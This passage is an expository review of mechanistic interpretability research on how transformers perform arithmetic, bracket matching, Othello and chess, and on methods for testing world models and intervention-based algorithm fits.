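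They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the ones that would last to the end provided on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer cut accuracy nearly to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism. In the small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, a general procedure replaced a memorised table. But Pythia could already do arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint studied, and what it did before then is unknown.

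### Adding with waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had published a rival description a few months before, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, on additions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of unseen problems right.

They converted each layer's contribution into scores for all the numbers from 0 to 520 and found repeating patterns. For example, when the answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the score of every even number. Any such pattern can be written as a sum of waves, and the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. These give the answer's remainder when divided by numbers such as 2 and 10. Waves with much longer periods raise the scores of all the numbers near the answer.

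The model needs both kinds. Zhou and colleagues filtered slow or fast waves out of every layer's output and measured the accuracy that was left:

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The MLPs provide nearly all of the rough estimate, while attention contributes more to the exact remainder. The model's errors fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLPs, it was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

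This is much like the invented network with remainder detectors and a range detector. The remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine the last digit. The remaining candidates are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one.

The waves seem to come from how the model learns to represent numbers during ordinary training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and held them fixed.

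There is less evidence for models without fine-tuning. GPT-J and another open model, Phi-2, show similar waves when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Most of their errors are multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), as expected if the last digit is more reliable than the estimate.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a more specific proposal about models that had no extra training. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the model represents a number a by its position on four circles, with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line:

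B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T]

This makes nine quantities, and a fixed matrix turns them into the model's activations. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the paper calls the arrangement a generalised helix. Adding 100 to a number leaves its position on all four circles unchanged, so the line is needed to distinguish a sum of 42 from one of 142.

To test this, they patched the fitted helix into the model in place of the first number's real activations. At the best layer in GPT-J, the helix raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real activations. The nine directions that captured most of the variation in the activations raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, which suggests that it wasn't just due to the flexibility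 of the mapping. The effect remained when they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest.

They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, and a formula with the same four periods described how these neurons respond. Replacing their real inputs with values from the formula kept roughly 75% of their performance.

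Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock procedure. They show that the models represent both the input numbers and the sum as helices, but they could not isolate the step in between, which they suspect multiplies cosines and sines. That multiplication is what distinguished the Clock from the Pizza in the small networks, so "Clock" is a loose name for what happens in GPT-J. The helix for a + b also fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98%, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified procedure.

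When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A failure to carry would produce answers that are 10 too low, but only in sums where the last digits add up to 10 or more, and errors of 10 too low were not significantly more common in those sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute the errors to the last stage, where numbers 10 above and below the right answer also get high scores and the model is biased towards smaller numbers.

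### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from units called features that are easier to label than neurons, and followed the influence of each feature on the answer. Two paths run side by side:

- The rough path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92".
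- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5".

Together they single out 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the traced paths.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like one entry in a table of single-digit sums. The researchers explain why the network needs such a step. If a neuron reads the two numbers a and b directly, the input to its nonlinear function is a quantity that depends on a plus a quantity that depends on b. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active on both sums that make 5, that total is positive, so it is also active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. No neuron can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. This limit applies whatever procedure the network follows, so even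 a network that adds exactly can be expected to contain neurons that look like rough heuristics.

Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 shut down the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. With the 6 features inhibited, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. With the 9 features inhibited, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the account doesn't predict every outcome.

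### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 follows a wave with a period of 5 and a cut-off, and a neuron that responds to a range of numbers follows part of a wave with a long period. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku match the rough estimate and the exact remainder that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

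The waves don't explain every feature, though. Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics include remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, which the helix's four periods don't produce. Each of these divisors matched at least one neuron. Anthropic's researchers found features for sums that start with particular digits, which waves also describe badly. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them one part of a larger mechanism.

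Researchers still disagree about whether the rules share an intermediate quantity. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated heuristics. But at some layers of GPT-J, a nine-parameter helix for a + b describes the activations at the final position better than a general-purpose 27-dimensional summary. One description of the sum works across many inputs, as it should if the model uses a unified algorithm.

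Similarly, the feature for 6 plus 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also active when the model predicts the year in an academic citation. The year before the first volume of the journal *Polymer* was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature even for sums that are not written with a plus sign.

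Small networks show how both views could be right. Each neuron in Yip and colleagues' network responds most strongly to one angle and looks like a narrow rule when examined alone, but together the neurons approximate an integral. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, because nobody has isolated the step that builds the helix for a + b. The evidence fits an approximate procedure that finds the sum's rough size and last digit, with many overlapping rules carrying out each part and some rules outside the procedure.

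The published scores cannot be used to tell which account explains more, because they measure different things on different prompts. Two of the studies traced how GPT-J adds. One used bare prompts and numbers up to 300, and the model got 23% of additions right. The other used numbers up to 99 and the instruction "Output ONLY a number", and the model got 80.5% right. Both studies ran their patching experiments only on correct answers, so they were explaining different sets of sums even though the model was the same. Zhou and colleagues used their whole test set, but fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism they were studying.

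### Longer numbers in Gemma-2-2b

All of these accounts assume that a number is a single token. Models in the Gemma 2 family split numbers into digits, so they have to combine the digits and produce the answer in several steps. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether Gemma-2-2b adds long numbers the same way it adds short ones. They used 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. Sun's later study of circuit stability used the same model and problems.

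Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and was higher when the longer number came first. From this pattern, the researchers guessed that the problems fell into three groups: those with two numbers of equal length, those with a single-digit number, and the rest. They then patched each attention head to see how much it mattered for each group.

Problems in the same group relied on similar heads, which differed from those used in other groups. For numbers of equal length, most of the important heads were in layers 14 to 17. For problems with a single-digit number, they clustered in early and late layers, and for the remaining problems they were spread through the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms, and call these switches algorithmic phase transitions.

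The evidence does not fully support this. The researchers acknowledge that they did not work out what procedure the model follows in any of the groups. They also patched only attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly store facts, but the studies of single-token sums found that MLPs do most of the arithmetic and attention heads fetch information. An eight-digit number takes up eight positions and a one-digit number only one, so different heads might fetch the digits while the MLPs do the same calculation. The results show that the model's routing depends on the length of the numbers, and perhaps its procedure does too.

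### Competing rules for closing brackets

Bracket matching is a useful comparison because the correct rule is simple. In the unfinished line of code `print(str(str(512`, three brackets are open, so three closing brackets must follow. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on lines that needed one to four closing brackets. Each model has a single token for each number of closing brackets, so it only has to choose among four tokens. All seven models were perfect with one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and all four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

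Rai and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which token each head and neuron would predict on its own. Most of the useful components were reliable for only one number of brackets. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, 27 heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one of the four numbers of brackets, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

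Neurons are less flexible because each one adds a fixed pattern of scores to the tokens and can change only the pattern's strength and sign. Rai and colleagues therefore reason that a neuron can serve at most two of the four cases. One CodeLlama neuron promotes the single-bracket token when its activation is negative. When its activation is positive, it promotes both the three-bracket and four-bracket tokens, so it can't promote the right token without also promoting a wrong one. The researchers found hardly any components that promote a token only when it is correct. The model's choice depends on the sum of many imprecise contributions, much as in a bag of heuristics.

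If a model errs because unreliable heads outweigh a few reliable ones, giving the reliable heads more weight should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% in both the three-bracket and four-bracket cases. They boosted the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy with one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the heads can't just be adding brackets everywhere. With up to 60 boosted heads, every model reached about 100% in all four cases except GPT-2 small, which still failed with four brackets.

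So a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks a sound rule. The modular addition networks were in a similar state midway through training. The bracket study establishes less about what the sound rule is. Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if its output is accurate for more than one number of brackets, a test that does not require knowing how it counts. All the prompts for a given number of brackets used one template, with only the number inside changing, so a head could be right in all four cases by recognising the four templates. The researchers say the artificial data may exaggerate the benefits of their method.

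One model may also contain several sound rules. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two disjoint sets of four heads raised accuracy with four brackets to about 100%. However, boosting heads that matter earlier in the computation can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten heads raised accuracy to about 100%, but also boosting five heads that pass information between earlier positions lowered it to 4%.

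The same method helped some models with arithmetic. Boosting 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7%, but it raised Llama3-8B's addition accuracy only from 82.3% to 84.3%. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition, so either it had no reliable heads for addition or the ranking method did not find any.

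## Board games and rule-based tasks: evidence where the correct rule is known

In a board game or an artificial task, unlike in ordinary text, the experimenter knows the rules, usually generates the training data, and can calculate the true position after every move. That position is a natural intermediate variable for the high-level model. Researchers can ask whether the network represents the position, whether it uses that representation, and how it computes it. These are separate questions, because a network may contain an accurate representation of the board that has no effect on its output, or it may rely on one computed from hundreds of unreliable rules.

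### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 followed by D3, with no information about a board, colours or captures.

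After training, Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C4, one of Othello's four possible opening moves.

They looked for the board state in the network's activations using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact from activations. Each probe had to classify squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong, while a probe with one hidden layer got only about 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of one-hidden-layer probe got roughly 25% wrong on an untrained network.

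The linear probe failed because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" to the player about to move. Linear probes for these categories were up to 99.6% accurate. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, so recovering a disc's colour requires an "exclusive or" of its "mine"/"yours" label and whether the move is odd or even, which a weighted sum of the two cannot compute.

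To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed one square by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in every layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc's colour, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. This supports a two-step high-level model, in which the network computes the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board.

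Being able to decode the board from a network's activations isn't enough to show that the network uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use it to make predictions.

The two-step model also fits the opening and middle of a game better than the end. If the network always computed the board first, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the full set of legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the reverse. The trend remained when they required only 90% of the board to be readable, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the late-game predictions, with 0.11 mistakes compared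 with 1.99 without the intervention. The network may therefore make a quick prediction in early layers and use the board to correct it in later ones.

### Hundreds of local rules

An eight-layer network has to work out the whole position largely in parallel. It has too few layers to replay up to 60 moves one after another, and it can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because the layers that could have used that board have already run by the time it is ready.

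Telling whether a square is empty is easy because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, and the same simple procedure works for every square. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used. A probe applied after those heads could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

Disc colours are harder for the model to compute. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of one square in one game, traces the model's answer to a rule in the first layers. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts the model's representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It ignores the colours of B4 and C4, so it can shift all three squares the wrong way if the player took A4 to capture discs along a different line. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

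The case study was part of a larger project, whose researchers argued in a 2024 interim report that many such rules together compute the board. They also found local rules in the step from board to legal moves. A move is legal if at least one of several patterns is present, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own discs. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns and found 610 neurons that matched groups of them with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.99. Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because nobody can legally play in a corner during the first few moves.

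The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm. They also warned that the network, with 25 million weights, may be much too large for this task, which would give it room for more rules than a typical language model could devote to a task.

One short rule generates the whole list of patterns, so the list is much more orderly than "bag" suggests. The rule is to choose a square, one of eight directions, and a number of opposing discs to trap. Exactly 1,036 of these combinations fit on the board. An ordinary computer program would check them in a loop, but a transformer has to check them all at once, using separate neurons, so we should expect separate neurons for separate squares under either account. The colour rules differ in that they are often wrong individually and depend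 on one another for correction.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to whole layers by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when such neurons were replaced with their trees, but did much worse when the neurons were removed or fixed at their average values.

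More selective ablations had a modest effect in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the pattern, compared with 0.76% of the others. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons are specific to the pattern. But in most positions the move kept a substantial probability without them, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. Some of these may also be simple rules, because the trees test at most four conditions in a row and a pattern with three trapped discs needs five.

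A 2025 follow-up post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested similar rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end. The author matched neurons to rules, then ablated all the neurons except those whose rules applied to the current move. If the rules were enough, the network should still have flipped the right discs. The network did no better than with every neuron ablated, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons active.

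The author calls this only "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, because the test covered one narrow family of rules, the criterion for matching neurons was loose, and the author had checked only one example thoroughly and could not rule out a bug. The author also proposes a more uniform mechanism, in which attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves and give most weight to recent moves that flipped it. This mechanism reproduced the attention layers' colour readings with 81.8% accuracy, and the author considers it a rough approximation.

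The Othello work distinguishes a unified representation from a unified computation. The network represents the board in the same format across games and positions, and the same intervention on that representation works almost everywhere. This is evidence for a unified algorithm if the criterion is shared intermediate quantities. But the network could still compute the board using many local rules.

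Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the board from the rules by training networks on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could change the internal board in the variant almost as well as probes trained on the variant itself, so the networks used a shared representation of the board for two different sets of rules. When the researchers scrambled the names of the squares, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A single rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while rotating randomised directions in the same way gave only 0.68.

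### Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT needs only the rules of the game, but a strong chess player also has to find good moves. The standard method is to look ahead by considering a move, the opponent's reply and what to play next. A network could instead recognise promising moves from patterns on the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. This chess engine normally combines its network with an explicit search program, so they studied the network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each square of the board as a token.

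"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because the chess network Leela solved them but a weaker version of it did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

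To create a second board for activation patching, Jenner and colleagues generated small random changes to the original and selected those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the follow-up move, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

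One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. On average, this had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up square, so that Leela could not compute what the piece would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

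A probe identified the destination of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on a later move, which is a narrower claim than that Leela searches. Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They don't have a precise description of the algorithm or know why the square of the opponent's reply matters less. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

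A familiar mating pattern could also explain part of the result, since a network that had learned "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as one unit would still need information from h4. The heads that follow piece movements suggest a more general mechanism, but the experiments do not show how far it extends beyond familiar combinations.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

The Othello and chess studies begin by examining the network's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a network's predictions are consistent with one another in the way they would be if it tracked the true state. Checking single predictions can miss serious failures, as a simplified version of Connect Four shows. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program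 that ignores the board and always predicts that all seven columns are legal is correct for (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%, of possible boards.

Their two tests look further ahead:

- *Compression* takes two histories that lead to the same state. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* takes two histories that lead to different states. The network should find the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

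The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. In the table, a detour means that the researchers replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, with the stated probability at each step.

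| Training routes | Location readable by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The failures with 1% detours suggest that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens, so only about a third of them would have met any detour, which is close to the share that failed.

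Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors were not the cause.

Some of the low scores may reflect the training data more than the map. A network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but pointless turn a low probability, and the tests count a turn as rejected if its probability is below 1%. This explanation is weaker for the network trained on random walks, which still failed the compression test half the time. The detours matter most in practice because the network has to continue from wherever it ends up.

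The same tests support the earlier findings about Othello-GPT. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while a version trained on championship games did badly on both. The tests also exposed inconsistencies in older language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle with three people but had a compression precision of only 0.21, so it often allowed different further clues after two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

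### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a transformer carries over to a new task. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

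The comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Learning that mass would have barely improved the network's predictions, and the data may have carried little information about it. But distance follows directly from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave it out. The specific formulas deserve little weight, since an automatic search will fit some expression even to erratic predictions. They show that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but not that it contains five other laws.

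The Othello results seem to contradict the probing studies. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples and checked how they labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. The pretrained transformer scored 0.703 on this measure, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.708. It was worse at separating different positions, scoring 0.624 against the untrained network's 0.843.

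Networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When fine-tuned to output the board itself, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that late in the game, networks often work out the legal moves before the full board. But fine-tuning can build on whatever features are easiest to reuse, so a poor result does not prove that the original network had no usable board. The network may have an accurate board that works for one task but not rely on it when it learns another.

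### Two ways to track a permutation

The taxi and Othello networks show that training data can affect how much structure a network learns. In more controlled tasks, researchers can study which procedure emerges and sometimes steer training towards a particular one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models to track a few objects through a series of reorderings and give the final order.

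The models consistently learned one of two procedures. The first, an associative scan, combines neighbouring reorderings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one reordering remains. Eight reorderings therefore take three rounds instead of seven steps. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result. The second procedure starts by computing parity, which is whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half the possible orders, for example 60 of the 120 orders of five objects. A scan then determines which of the remaining orders to output.

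Both procedures can give the right answer, but models that learned the pure scan tended to generalise better and learn faster than those that learned the parity version, which combines a useful shortcut with a general algorithm. An intermediate training task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity could push a model towards either procedure.

### Data that favour a rule over token statistics

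Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied an even simpler choice. Their networks saw one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then two new tokens, which they had to continue in the same pattern. After "cat dog dog", for instance, the correct token to follow "sun tree" is "tree".

To test for an abstract rule, the researchers averaged the activations at the example's last token for each pattern, then swapped the two averages. If the network represents the token's role as A or B, it should switch to the answer for the other pattern. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it switches.

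| What the researchers varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always have the same role | 100% | about 0% | 0% | 98% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new problems, so a low flip rate is unsurprising. The vocabulary result is more informative because networks with 100 tokens answered new problems correctly but hardly responded to the exchange. The last row suggests that they might rely on each token's role. If a token is always an A or always a B in training, a network can identify the pattern from the example's last token without comparing tokens. When Li and Webb reversed these roles in the test, networks with 100 tokens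 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still did well.

In networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the networks had become accurate. Similarly, a general procedure replaced memorised answers in the modular addition networks. But in the small-vocabulary networks the earlier method already worked on new problems, so neither training accuracy nor ordinary test accuracy would have revealed the change. A low flip rate shows only that this particular representation of the rule was absent or had no effect, so it does not identify the earlier method.

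Architecture mattered much less than the data. Transformers lacking some features that seem suited to symbolic rules still had flip rates of about 90% to 100%, and plain multilayer perceptrons showed the same signs of an abstract rule.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Researchers can also start with a known procedure by building it into the network before training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that many networks have architectures based on an algorithm, but that ordinary training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to it. They call this the algorithmic alignment gap.

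Their network classifies images of textures. Its initial weights exactly implement the scattering transform, a standard method that filters an image at several scales and directions and averages the results. Training then adjusts the weights, with a penalty proportional to

‖Θ − Θ₀‖²,

the squared distance between the current weights Θ and the initial weights Θ₀. The researchers prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows roughly in proportion to R/√M, where R is the largest distance allowed and M is the number of training images. Four times as many images therefore allow about twice the distance for the same bound.

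In experiments on four image collections with very little training data, the network beat all the alternatives, including the fixed scattering transform and the same architecture with random initial weights. With more data, another trainable design overtook it on the collection that least resembled textures. Networks that stayed closer to their starting point tended to have smaller gaps between training and test performance, and their filters still looked like those of the original transform.

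Distance between weights is an imperfect measure of whether a network still implements the algorithm. Swapping two neurons can change the weights a lot and do no harm, while a change of 0.01 in two weights would ruin the hand-built network for comparing two pairs. Zhang and colleagues partly deal with this fragility by requiring that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the output. Their network starts as an exact implementation, so interchange interventions after training could measure how much of each original step remains.

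## Intervention tests: how well a proposed algorithm or circuit fits

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of matching interventions on a proposed algorithm and a network after which their outputs agree. It doesn't show where the failures occur, so an IIA of 70% leaves open whether the algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) raises this problem.

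Two invented cases with 1,000 inputs show why that matters. In the first, the algorithm fits 837 inputs perfectly, and every intervention that involves any of the other 163 fails, so 70% of interventions succeed (0.837 × 0.837). In the second, each intervention has a 70% chance of succeeding, whatever the inputs. An exchange between two inputs then works in both directions only 49% of the time, and the largest group of inputs in which every exchange works has about 15. Both algorithms get the same score, but the first is a good account of most inputs, while the second applies reliably to almost none.

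### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, which makes 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote seven small high-level models of X + Y + Z. Each has one intermediate variable, which represents a stage that the network might have reached:

- It holds X, Y or Z separately (three models).
- It has added two of the numbers, X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z (three models).
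- It has the total (one model).

They then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in all 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could find all three separate numbers with high accuracy, but by layer 11 they could find only the total. The scores changed gradually in between, with no single layer where the network did the addition. X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can combine X with Y before it reaches Z.

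The total scored 100% in every layer, even early ones where the network had not yet added anything. An exchange that copies everything relevant to the answer always changes the answer as predicted, even if the three numbers are still separate. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this the trivial model.

They infer from the middling scores that the network is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. That is plausible, but a middle layer might instead hold both a half-finished sum and remnants of the separate numbers on every input. Swapping only one of these would then change the output correctly in some cases and not in others. Average scores by layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

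### Different procedures for different inputs

If the network treats some inputs differently from others, a more accurate description would reflect that. A combined model assigns each input to one of several high-level models, and only that model's variable is active. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented rule. The combined model adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and uses the trivial model if X is larger.

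They measure a combined model in two ways. Faithfulness is its IIA, and strength is the share of inputs that it assigns to a model other than the trivial one. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. Assigning every input to "add X and Y first" gives full strength, but faithfulness may be low. Their method looks for the greatest strength at a chosen level of faithfulness:

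1. For each high-level model, exchange the variable between every pair of inputs in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both exchanges succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with the others.
3. Build a group in that order, as long as the average score within it stays at or above the chosen level.
4. Keep the model with the largest group, set those inputs aside and repeat with the rest. The trivial model gets whatever is left over.

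The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never reconsiders, so it can miss a better division.

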